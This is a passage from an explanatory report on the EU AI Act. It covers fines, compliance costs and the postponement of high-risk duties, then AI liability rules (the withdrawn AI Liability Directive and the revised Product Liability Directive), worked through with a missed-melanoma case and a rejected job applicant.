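Member states set the penalties within the limits in Article 99. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most high-risk duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect information. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones.

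In 2026, lawmakers extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap software company with a turnover of €120 million now faces a maximum fine of €3.6 million for breaching its high-risk duties, down from €15 million. Lawmakers also allowed fines for companies that fail to provide the information and help Article 25 requires along the supply chain.

The AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises. It can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99(4), such as the right to an explanation. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for as long as the company refuses to cooperate or comply.

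Only a designated authority can use these powers. Member states should have designated theirs by 2 August 2025, but Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported in early 2026 that several had not.

### What compliance costs

For certain high-risk systems, the Commission estimates that the Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system to a company's normal spending, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). The Commission's 2021 estimate was much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these came to between 5% and 9% of the value of an average high-risk system, which the estimate assumed to be about €170,000.

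The 2021 figures were disputed at once. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, calculated that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, mostly to set up a quality management system. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had helped prepare the Commission's estimates, replied that the setup cost applied only to companies without such a quality system. It also objected to treating the highest figures as typical, because many companies already test and document their software.

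The two sides were partly describing different companies. A medical device manufacturer already needs a quality management system and will mainly have to extend it, while a recruitment start-up may have to create one from nothing. Lawmakers responded in 2026 by letting small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version of certain elements of the system, an option previously limited to companies with fewer than ten employees. But a start-up with a large corporate investor may not qualify, because companies with partner or linked enterprises are excluded.

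The cost per employer also depends on how many employers buy the tool. If compliance costs €40,400 and the provider sells its tool to 200 employers, the cost is about €200 for each. An employer that builds a tool only for itself bears the whole amount. Neither calculation includes the continuing cost of human oversight or of checks after each update.

### The case for and against self-assessment

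Self-assessment is normal in EU product law for many ordinary products, and manufacturers know their products better than an outsider who visits for a few days. Requiring a notified body to check every recruitment, education and credit system would also be difficult while few organisations have the expertise. Small providers might wait months for an appointment.

Discrimination is harder to notice than a physical defect. The owner of a toaster that catches fire knows something is wrong, but a rejected job applicant sees only her own rejection, and the employer may have no reason to compare outcomes for men and women. Authorities that rely on complaints will therefore miss many biased tools, and by the time they investigate, the provider may have deleted the training data.

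An outside assessment does not guarantee safety either. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years, although a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. Notified bodies are also paid by the providers they assess, which gives them a commercial reason to keep those providers as customers.

For recruitment tools, an outside test of the finished product might be a reasonable compromise. An independent laboratory could compare how a tool rates invented CVs with and without a career break, at much lower cost than a full assessment. The Act does not require such a test, but a provider could commission one voluntarily.

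### Was the postponement justified?

Besides pointing to late standards and missing national authorities, lawmakers concluded that keeping the original dates risked raising costs significantly.

Critics objected that people would have to wait longer for protection. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. The AI Act's delay for Annex III systems is 16 months, but its effects can last longer because tools that first go on sale during those months fall under the exemption for older systems.

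Others thought lawmakers had changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". That description of the amendments is fair for the ranking tool's provider, whose duties on data, records and oversight will be much the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. It is less fair for the product rules, because lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach.

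The lawmakers' reasons for postponement are strongest for biometric systems and regulated products. Without standards, their providers may lose the option of self-assessment and would then depend on notified bodies that might not be ready. The reasons are weaker for recruitment tools, whose providers can assess themselves with or without a standard. They hardly apply to the duty to tell applicants that an employer uses AI to assess them, because employers need no technical standard to do this, but lawmakers postponed this duty along with the others.

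The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which give companies more certainty, but the duties may begin before the standards are ready. EN 18286 took about a year to get from public consultation to the Official Journal. If the draft on data quality entered consultation in September 2026 as planned and takes as long, providers of recruitment tools will have less than three months to apply it before their duties begin.

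## Why is it hard to win compensation for harm from AI, and what remedy did the EU abandon?

The AI Act gives people harmed by a faulty system no right to compensation, so they have to rely on liability law, which is mostly national in the EU. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published with the white paper, describes the two main kinds of liability law.

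Under fault-based liability, the injured person must prove that someone acted wrongly, that she suffered damage, and that the wrongful act caused the damage. Strict liability does not require proof of wrongful conduct. National laws often impose it on people who create a particular risk for others, such as car owners. Since 1985, EU law has made producers strictly liable for defective products. The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

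One accident can lead to several claims. A person hit by a car typically has a strict liability claim against the owner and a fault-based claim against the driver. If the car had a defect, the person also has a product liability claim against the manufacturer. In practice, compulsory motor insurance pays first, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. EU product liability law does not require producers to carry insurance.

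### What makes AI cases difficult

To show why an AI system went wrong, an injured person may need to understand its algorithm and its data. The European Commission warned that the necessary expertise could cost more than many people can afford, and that they might not get access to the algorithm and data without help from the company they want to sue.

It may also be unclear whom to sue. If a smart home fails to warn its owner of a fire, the cause might lie with the maker of the smoke detector, the software developer, the installer or the internet provider. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), written by independent experts for the Commission, explains why a defect in the detector can also be hard to prove. An error in its software is harder to find than faulty wiring, which an investigator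 can see, and harder still if the software has changed through updates or further learning.

Product liability law also had gaps. Software that controlled a physical product counted as part of that product, but it was unclear whether software sold separately was a product. Under the 1985 rules, a producer could also escape liability if the defect did not exist when the product went on sale, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. The first defence was especially useful to producers whose products changed after sale.

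The standard of proof differs by country. According to the expert group, common law countries require a probability above 50%, while most civil law systems traditionally require something close to certainty. A claimant who falls just short usually receives nothing, although some legal systems award damages in proportion to the probability.

The expert group found that national rules gave victims at least basic protection, and the Commission agreed that existing law could in principle deal with harm from AI. Both relied mainly on legal analysis and hypothetical cases, so they could explain how a claim might fail but not how often claims fail.

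### The 2019 proposal to hold missing logs against the defendant

The expert group proposed linking liability to record-keeping. Producers would have to build logging into their technology if logs were typically essential for finding out whether one of the technology's risks had caused harm. Logging would also have to be proportionate, given its cost and feasibility, the size of the risk, other ways to get the information and the effect on other people's rights. If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the log should have helped to prove, unless the defendant disproved it.

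In the group's example, two self-driving cars exchange signals about which should enter a lane first, then collide. The injured passenger sues the operator of the other car, who refuses to disclose its log. The court therefore presumes that the other car signalled it would give way but drove on anyway. If the car had never recorded the signals, its operator would still have to pay, but could recover the money from the manufacturer. The group did not want to require logging in every product. A talking doll, for instance, would have to record children's conversations, and the harm to their privacy would outweigh the benefit.

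The AI Act's logging rules contain no such presumption. A clinic may have lawfully deleted the skin-lesion software's log by the time anyone discovers a missed melanoma. The expert group's wording would have covered that case too, because it applied whenever the log was missing.

The group made several other proposals on proof:

- If a company broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, it would have to disprove causation, fault or the existence of a defect.
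- If proving a defect or fault was disproportionately difficult or expensive, the burden of proof would also shift to the defendant, once the victim had shown that the technology caused the harm.
- If several companies jointly supplied a system and the victim could not tell whose part had failed, all of them would be liable.

The experts also considered the reverse of the first rule, a presumption in favour of companies that followed the safety rules. They rejected it because the technology was changing faster than lawmakers could update the rules.

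Hospitals would have been liable for autonomous technology as they are for human assistants. If a surgical robot malfunctioned in a way nobody could have foreseen, a hospital that had taken every precaution would still be liable wherever national law made it liable for its staff. The experts did not fully agree on how to judge a machine's performance. They leaned towards comparing it with a human, and with other available technology once machines became safer than people. Under the comparison with a human, a hospital would be responsible if its software missed a melanoma that a competent dermatologist would have recognised.

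The group also recommended strict liability for operators of technology that people use in public places and that could typically cause significant harm. In February 2020, the Commission consulted the public on this idea, on compulsory insurance and on easing the burden of proof for all other AI.

### Parliament's plan for strict liability

The European Parliament cannot formally propose most EU laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so. It made such a request in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution with a complete draft regulation attached. According to Parliament's record of the vote on 20 October 2020, 626 members voted in favour, 25 voted against and 40 abstained.

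The draft made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable. An operator could be the organisation that decided to use the system and benefited from it, or a company that continuously shaped its features and supplied data and support in the background. Neither could avoid liability by showing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The only general defence was force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond the operator's control. Operators also had to be insured.

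Compensation was capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that led to a verifiable financial loss. Each cap covered the total paid to everyone harmed by the same operation of a system. If a delivery robot injured four people who each had losses of €1 million, they would share €2 million, or €500,000 each.

Parliament's definition of high risk was narrower than the AI Act's in one respect. It covered autonomous systems that could cause significant harm "in a manner that is random", such as a machine moving through a public square. The draft contrasted this with surgery in a hospital, where the people at risk are known and have usually consented. So the skin-lesion software would probably have stayed off the list.

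For systems not on the list, liability would still have depended on fault, but the court would have presumed that the operator was at fault. A patient suing over the skin-lesion software would therefore not have had to prove that the hospital was careless. The hospital could have rebutted the presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates.

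### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission chose a more cautious approach in its *AI Liability Directive* (2022), proposed on 28 September. It kept fault-based liability but tried to make fault easier to prove. Most businesses that replied to its consultation considered strict liability disproportionate, while citizens, consumer organisations and universities strongly supported it. The Commission also argued that the AI products most likely to justify strict liability were not yet widely available. It promised to reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after the deadline for putting the directive into national law.

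The directive would have covered only fault-based claims outside contract. Member states could keep or adopt rules more favourable to victims.

#### Access to evidence: Article 3

Article 3 would have let injured people obtain documents that the AI Act does not entitle them to see. National courts could have ordered disclosure under these conditions:

1. The evidence concerned a specific high-risk AI system suspected of having caused damage.
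2. It was relevant, and it was at the disposal of the system's provider, another company with a provider's duties, or the deployer (which the proposal called the "user").
3. A person who had not yet sued had already asked for the evidence and met with a refusal, and could present enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible.
4. A person who had already sued had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant before asking the court to order someone else to disclose it.
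5. Disclosure was necessary and proportionate, taking into account trade secrets and other legitimate interests.

A claimant could also have asked the court to order that evidence be preserved. Such an order could have stopped a provider from deleting its training data during a lawsuit.

If a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court had to presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption. Refusing a private request for evidence before the court became involved did not trigger it.

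#### The presumption of causation: Article 4

Even with the documents, a claimant might be unable to show that a company's mistake had led the system to produce a particular result. Article 4 would have required courts to presume this link if three conditions were met:

1. The claimant had proved that the defendant, or someone for whom it was responsible, breached a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred. A breach presumed under Article 3 also counted.
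2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had proved that this output or failure caused the damage.

Further conditions depended on the system and the defendant.

| Type of claim | Additional condition |
|---|---|
| Against the provider of a high-risk system | The breach had to concern data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, or a failure to correct, withdraw or recall the system immediately. The court had to consider the provider's risk management. |
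| Against the deployer of a high-risk system | It was enough to prove that the deployer had not followed the instructions for using or monitoring the system, had not suspended its use when necessary, or had fed it irrelevant data. |
| Any claim about a high-risk system | The presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. |
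| Any claim about another AI system | The presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. |
| Against someone using AI privately | The person had to have materially interfered with how the system operated, or failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. |

In every case the defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its breach could not have caused the damage.

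The list for providers included the data rules in Article 10(2) to (4) of the AI Act, so evidence of poor training data could have helped a victim win compensation. It did not include the duties to keep logs and technical documentation, because the Commission reasoned that failing to file a document does not change what a system does.

This made the link between records and liability weaker than the expert group had wanted. Article 3 also covered only evidence that a company had at its disposal, so a provider that had never kept a log had none to disclose, and the missing log alone did not trigger a presumption. Companies still had some incentive to keep good records, because a defendant could avoid the presumption of causation if the claimant had access to enough evidence.

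### A missed melanoma under both sets of rules

Suppose a woman with dark skin has a mole examined at a hospital. The hospital's skin-lesion software classes it as harmless, and the hospital sends her home. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds a melanoma that has spread. The woman suspects that the supplier trained the software on too few images of dark skin.

Under ordinary fault rules, a patient harmed after a doctor relied on AI software could sue the hospital if its staff had been careless, for instance by ignoring obvious warning signs or using a camera that the software's instructions ruled out. But if a careful doctor would also have relied on the software, there may be no fault. National law sometimes helps patients establish causation. German law, for example, presumes that a gross treatment error caused the patient's injury if the error was capable of causing it.

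To win against the supplier, she would have to prove that it was careless in choosing its data, and that this led the software to misjudge her mole. The second point can defeat her even if the first is clear. Suppose the software misses 10 of every 100 melanomas on dark skin, and would have missed 6 with adequate data. If the better version would have caught every melanoma that the actual one caught, the probability that poor data caused any particular miss is:

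(10 − 6) / 10 = 40%

She would lose both in a court that requires a probability above 50% and in one that requires near certainty. If the better version would have missed only 2, the probability would be 80%, which would be enough in the first court but perhaps not in the second.

The 2022 proposal could have changed the result. If the court considered it reasonably likely that poor data had influenced the software, it would have presumed that it had, unless the supplier proved otherwise. The supplier might, for example, have retrained the software on better data and shown that it still misjudged her mole. The proposal set no percentage for "reasonably likely", so it is unclear whether 40% would have been enough.

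| What the patient must establish | Ordinary fault rules | 2022 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier breached a duty | She proves it | She proves it, possibly with documents disclosed by court order. The court presumes it if the supplier disobeys the order. |
| The breach led to the wrong result | She proves it | The court presumes it if the conditions in Article 4 are met |
| The wrong result delayed her treatment | She proves it | She proves it |
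| The delay made her illness worse | She proves it | She proves it |

She would still have to prove the last two steps. The software did not cause the cancer, so she would need medical evidence that treatment 14 months earlier would have left her better off. Proving the breach would also remain difficult because the AI Act does not specify how many images of dark skin make a data set "sufficiently representative".

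The proposal could also have excluded her claim altogether because, under recital 15, it did not apply if a human made the decision and the AI system only supplied information or advice. The directive would have covered her claim if the software had sorted patients automatically and sent her home without a doctor's assessment, but probably not if a dermatologist had looked at the mole, consulted the software and decided against a biopsy.

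The Commission explained that in such cases claimants can trace the damage to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. That is reasonable for a claim against the dermatologist but less convincing for one against the supplier, because the patient must still find out why the software gave bad advice. The legal scholar Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), considers the exclusion a serious weakness but suggests that courts could have narrowed it by applying the reasoning of *SCHUFA*, the credit-score case, to AI advice that substantially shaped a human decision.

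### The withdrawal

Lawmakers suspended work on the directive until they had adopted the AI Act. In July 2024, the Commission sent them an updated version, which appears in the Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024). That September, a study for Parliament recommended going further, with a regulation on liability for all software, including general-purpose AI.

On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it intended to withdraw the proposal. Its reason, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, was "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, the Commission published the formal withdrawal in the Official Journal on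 6 October 2025, following a meeting on 16 July.

The stated reason for abandoning the directive was a forecast, since Parliament and the Council had not yet tried to negotiate a final text. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page shows that Axel Voss, the member in charge of the file, planned to present a draft report in June 2025, with a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. Poland, which then chaired the Council's meetings, had expressed interest in continuing.

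The announcement came shortly after the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Frattone thinks American opposition may have influenced the Commission but notes that the proposal was already in difficulty. Parliament was divided. In May 2025, its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it.

### The arguments over the withdrawal

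Civil society organisations protested in an open letter and called for strong liability rules. Frattone gives two main reasons to regret the decision. Fines under the AI Act may not be enough to make companies act responsibly, and the prospect of paying damages would give them a further reason to comply. Also, victims who cannot get evidence may not sue, or may accept private settlements that never make clear who was responsible.

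Others considered the directive redundant. The law firm Reed Smith argued in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* that national liability law and the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, should be enough. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Voss also saw an overlap with the product liability rules, but believed those rules left enough gaps to justify going ahead. Product liability covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or violations of personality rights, for which a victim may still have to prove fault.

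A different criticism was that the directive would not have helped enough. Mindy Duffourc, a private law scholar, points out in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* that it would have made causation easier to prove but would not have defined fault in AI cases. If a hospital carefully uses an accurate but opaque system and the system makes a mistake, nobody may be at fault, and a presumption of causation is then useless. Duffourc would rather let national courts develop the law from real cases.

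The directive might also have failed to make the law more uniform. The Commission estimated that harmonised rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. But courts in 27 countries would have had to interpret terms such as "plausibility" and "excessively difficult", and each country would have kept its own definition of fault. Frattone therefore doubts that companies would have saved much on legal advice, and concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

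How much a victim loses from the directive's withdrawal depends on the kind of harm. The melanoma patient can still bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, and the directive might not have covered her anyway if a doctor made the decision. The withdrawal matters more to the job applicant whom the CV-ranking tool rejected automatically, because product liability does not cover discrimination. Under EU equality law, an employer must disprove discrimination once an applicant presents facts that suggest it, but those facts may be in records that she cannot see. Article 3 of the directive would have given her a way to obtain those records if national law allowed her a fault-based claim.

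## Who is liable now?

The AI Act does not fill the gap left by the withdrawn directive. No article gives victims a claim for damages, though none expressly rules one out. Article 85 lets people complain to an authority and Article 86 lets them ask for an explanation, whereas the GDPR expressly grants a right to compensation. Where the AI Act mentions damage, it refers to other laws. Under Articles 57(12) and 60(9), for example, companies that test AI under an authority's supervision or in real-world conditions remain liable under general EU and national liability law. Recital 9 states that the Act leaves existing rights to compensation intact, including those under the 1985 directive on defective products.

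EU law therefore has no general liability regime specific to AI, as Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. It does have a revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The new directive keeps strict liability for defective products. It also ends the old dispute about whether software sold on its own counts as a product, because Article 4 expressly includes software.

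### Which software the new rules cover

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is the text that lawmakers approved for signature. According to its recitals, the directive covers software however a company supplies it, whether as a program on a hospital's own computers or as an online service. The recitals also treat the provider of an AI system under the AI Act as a manufacturer.

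If the skin-lesion software wrongly classifies a lesion as "harmless", the error seems closer to a software fault than to wrong information in a file. The recitals exclude the content of files, such as e-books, but recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution", and here the software itself computes the classification. The manufacturer might still argue that the verdict is merely information, which is not a product. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product although its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

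Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. The exemption ends if they charge for the software, or if they ask for personal data that they use for more than improving its security or compatibility. If a manufacturer builds a free model developed by volunteers into its skin-lesion software, the manufacturer, not the volunteers, is liable for the model's defects.

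The new rules cover only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, regardless of when the injury occurs. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither directive. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

| Skin-lesion software | Which directive applies |
|---|---|
| First supplied in November 2026, with no substantial changes since | 1985 directive, even if it misses a melanoma in 2029 |
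| First supplied in January 2027 | Revised directive |
| First supplied in November 2026, substantially modified by an update in 2028 | Probably the revised directive, because its recitals treat the modified product as new |
| Online service that started in 2025 and receives only small updates | Probably the 1985 directive for existing customers, unclear for new ones |

Patients whose claims fall under the 1985 directive have some help proving them. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the Court of Justice accepted in a 2017 vaccine case that national courts may infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a product was defective and caused the harm, even without scientific consensus. The revised directive sometimes requires courts to make such inferences, which the old rules only allow.

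### Whom an injured person can sue

The main defendant is the manufacturer. This includes a company that sells someone else's software under its own name, and a hospital that develops diagnostic software for its own use. Depending on the case, the injured person can also claim from:

- the manufacturer of a defective component that the product's manufacturer built in or agreed to
- the importer and the authorised representative, if the manufacturer is based outside the EU, or the company that stores and ships the product if there is neither
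- a company that substantially modifies the product without the manufacturer's involvement and then supplies it or puts it into service
- a distributor, if nobody can identify a liable company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month
- an online marketplace, on the same terms as a distributor, if an average consumer would think that the marketplace or a trader under its control was the seller

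If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Neither a contract nor national law may limit that amount, so there are no caps like those Parliament proposed in 2020.

The developer of a general-purpose model could be liable as a component manufacturer, but only if the model itself is defective. The developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect lies in the design of the finished product. A developer that never offered its model for medical use could argue that the mistake was building a diagnostic tool on it.

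A hospital that only uses the software is not liable under the directive. Claims against it depend on national law.

### When AI software is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, so a particular patient's expectations do not count. Under Article 7, courts must take all circumstances into account, including how the manufacturer presents the product and the needs of the people it is for.

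The listed circumstances include the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The court may also consider when the product left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which for software may be many years.

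Article 7 also mentions products whose purpose is to prevent damage. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire has failed to serve that purpose. A patient could argue that skin-lesion software fails in the same way when it misses a melanoma. The manufacturer would reply that no diagnostic test finds every cancer and that nobody is entitled to expect one that does.

Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so the manufacturer could not avoid liability just by noting on page 60 of the instructions that its software is less reliable on dark skin. But a court may not find software defective solely because a better version came out later.

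In a 2015 case on pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, which Mondaq also describes, the Court of Justice held that if a group of devices failed significantly more often than normal, courts could treat every device in the group as defective, without proof that the claimant's own device was faulty. This reasoning suits software well, because every copy of a version has the same weaknesses. It is harder to decide what counts as normal. A court could compare the software's results on dark skin with its results on light skin, with those of competing products or with a dermatologist's, and each comparison might lead to a different answer.

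### Defences

Article 11 keeps the defence that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The defence no longer applies if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected online service within the manufacturer's control, or if the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed for safety. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that stops providing them risks liability. If it supplied the update and the hospital never installed it, the manufacturer is generally not responsible for the missing update.

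Article 11 also keeps the development risk defence, which applies when nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The court considers the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the manufacturer knew, and includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. The defence would be hard to apply to weak results on dark skin, since Buolamwini and Gebru had already pointed out the need to test melanoma software by skin type in 2018.

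Obeying the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on its CE mark or on a notified body's approval.

### What damage counts, and for how long

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Compensation includes resulting financial losses, such as lost income, while national law determines whether a victim is compensated for pain and suffering. The old €500 deduction for property damage disappears, as *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes for Austria.

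The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, although an insurer that has paid for a patient's treatment may take over her claim. An injured person must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. If an injury is slow to emerge, the limit is 25 years, but by then the provider may have lawfully destroyed its technical documentation.

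### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document or attend a hearing, and it can require the defendant to present complex evidence in an understandable form. The defendant can also ask for evidence, such as the patient's medical history.

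Article 9 helps only people who have already sued. The withdrawn directive would have let people seek evidence before deciding whether to sue. Whether they can do that now depends on national law. The new rules also do not cover evidence held by third parties. If the patient sues the manufacturer, the hospital is a third party, and it may hold the software's log. She may be able to get the entries about herself through her right of access under the GDPR.

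Article 10 then requires the court to presume certain facts:

- **A defect**, if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- **The causal link**, if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
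- **Either or both**, if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, in particular for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The last rule is the most important for AI. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and mentions cases where a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove this difficulty or explain how the system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

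### How a breach of the AI Act can help

The AI Act matters to a claim mainly through the presumption about mandatory safety requirements. The directive does not specify which parts of the Act qualify. The data rules in Article 10 of the Act are a strong candidate in the patient's case, because they require providers to look for biases likely to affect health and safety. If the skin-lesion software was trained on too few images of dark skin and then missed a melanoma on dark skin, the resulting damage is the kind these rules are meant to prevent. Failure to register the software in a public database would not qualify, because registration does not improve its diagnoses.

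The claimant must demonstrate the breach herself, and "sufficiently representative" is as hard to define in court as elsewhere. The datasheet and test reports she obtains through disclosure would help, as would a decision by a market surveillance authority. However, under the recitals, a recall or similar measure does not by itself create a presumption of defect.

For records, the effect depends on why they are missing.

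| What happened | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer has the record but does not disclose it as ordered | The court presumes a defect |
| The software cannot record events, although the law requires this | The court presumes a defect, according to recital 46 |
| The company deleted the log after the minimum period had passed | No automatic presumption |
| The company deleted the log or the technical file too early | The directive has no specific rule, but national law may penalise the destruction of evidence |

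The second row restores part of the expert group's 2019 proposal on missing logs. It also suggests a broad reading of "mandatory safety requirement", because a log helps to explain an injury afterwards but rarely prevents one. The 2019 proposal would also have covered the case in the third row, where the patient must now rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases.

Claimants cannot base a presumption on the AI Act's duties until those duties apply, which for medical devices means 2 August 2028. Even then, some older software will be exempt. A patient misdiagnosed in 2027 cannot base a presumption on the Act's rules for data or logs, but she can rely on the Medical Devices Regulation, which already requires software to perform reliably for its intended purpose. Manufacturers of AI products without such a sectoral law face less pressure from the presumption in the meantime, but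 their products must still offer the safety that people are entitled to expect.

### The missed melanoma under the new rules

Suppose the manufacturer first sold the skin-lesion software in January 2027, and the hospital used it to examine the woman from the earlier example. She can sue the manufacturer without proving that it was careless, even though a dermatologist also looked at the mole. The withdrawn directive would probably have excluded her claim because of the dermatologist's involvement, but under Article 13 of the new directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

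Suppose the court orders the manufacturer to disclose its test reports, and they show that the software misses 10 of every 100 melanomas on dark skin but 4 of every 100 on light skin. If the court finds that the software is defective and that the damage is typical of the defect, it must presume that the defect caused the damage. Delayed treatment and a worse prognosis are typical results of a missed melanoma. Unlike the presumption in the withdrawn directive, this one appears to cover every causal step from the defect to the patient's injury.

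The manufacturer will try to rebut it. In the earlier example, adequate training data would have reduced the misses from 10 to 6. The probability that properly trained software would have missed this melanoma as well is therefore:

6 / 10 = 60%

This might be enough to defeat her claim in a court that requires a probability above 50%, but it would not be enough in one that requires near certainty. That stricter standard would have defeated her under ordinary fault rules, but it would now help her, provided the court also applies it to the manufacturer's evidence. The directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, so the same patient with the same evidence could win in one country and lose in another.

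### What the rejected applicant can do

The applicant whom the ranking tool rejected has no product claim. Under recital 24, discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. If the rejection caused a medically recognised illness, the directive would cover that type of damage. She would still have to show that a tool for ranking CVs lacked the safety the public may expect, and few courts are likely to agree.

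The Product Liability Directive leaves claims under other laws intact. The Commission's 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), mentioned the planned AI Liability Directive as one of those laws. Without the AI Liability Directive, a claimant has three options.

| | Equality law | GDPR | National tort law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she can sue | Employer | Whoever is responsible for the processing, usually the employer | Employer or the tool's provider |
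| What she must prove | Facts that suggest discrimination | A breach, damage and the link between them | Usually fault, damage and the link between them |
| What the defendant must prove | That it did not discriminate, or that its criterion was justified | That it was not in any way responsible | Usually nothing until she has proved her case |
| What she can recover | Compensation under national rules, which must be effective | Financial and non-material losses | Often no purely financial losses |

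#### Equality law

Equality law is the best option for a woman rejected because of biased hiring software. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (C-177/88) in 1990 that a woman refused a job because of her sex does not have to prove that the employer was at fault. An employer should therefore find it hard to avoid liability by blaming a supplier's software for the bias.

She first has to present facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The explanation she obtained under the GDPR shows that she would have reached the pass mark without the career break. Together with statistics showing that women take more career breaks than men, this may be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer, who would then have to justify penalising career breaks.

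Applicants without such an explanation are in a weaker position. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a rejected software developer wanted to know whom the employer had hired and why. The Court held that EU equality law gave her no right to this information, but that a national court could count an employer's refusal to provide any information as one sign of discrimination. In the older *Danfoss* case (109/88), employees could not understand how their pay was set. The Court held that once a woman had shown that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the pay system was fair. Lawyers could use the same argument against an opaque ranking tool, though an individual applicant will rarely have the figures for a whole group.

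Compensation may also be modest. If the employer hires one in ten of the people it interviews, the applicant lost an interview because of the tool, but she probably would not have got the job anyway. In sex discrimination cases, member states may cap compensation if the employer proves that the only damage she suffered was its refusal to consider her application.

#### Data protection law

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial and non-material damage. The applicant could argue that a fully automated rejection breached Article 22, which permits such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with explicit consent.

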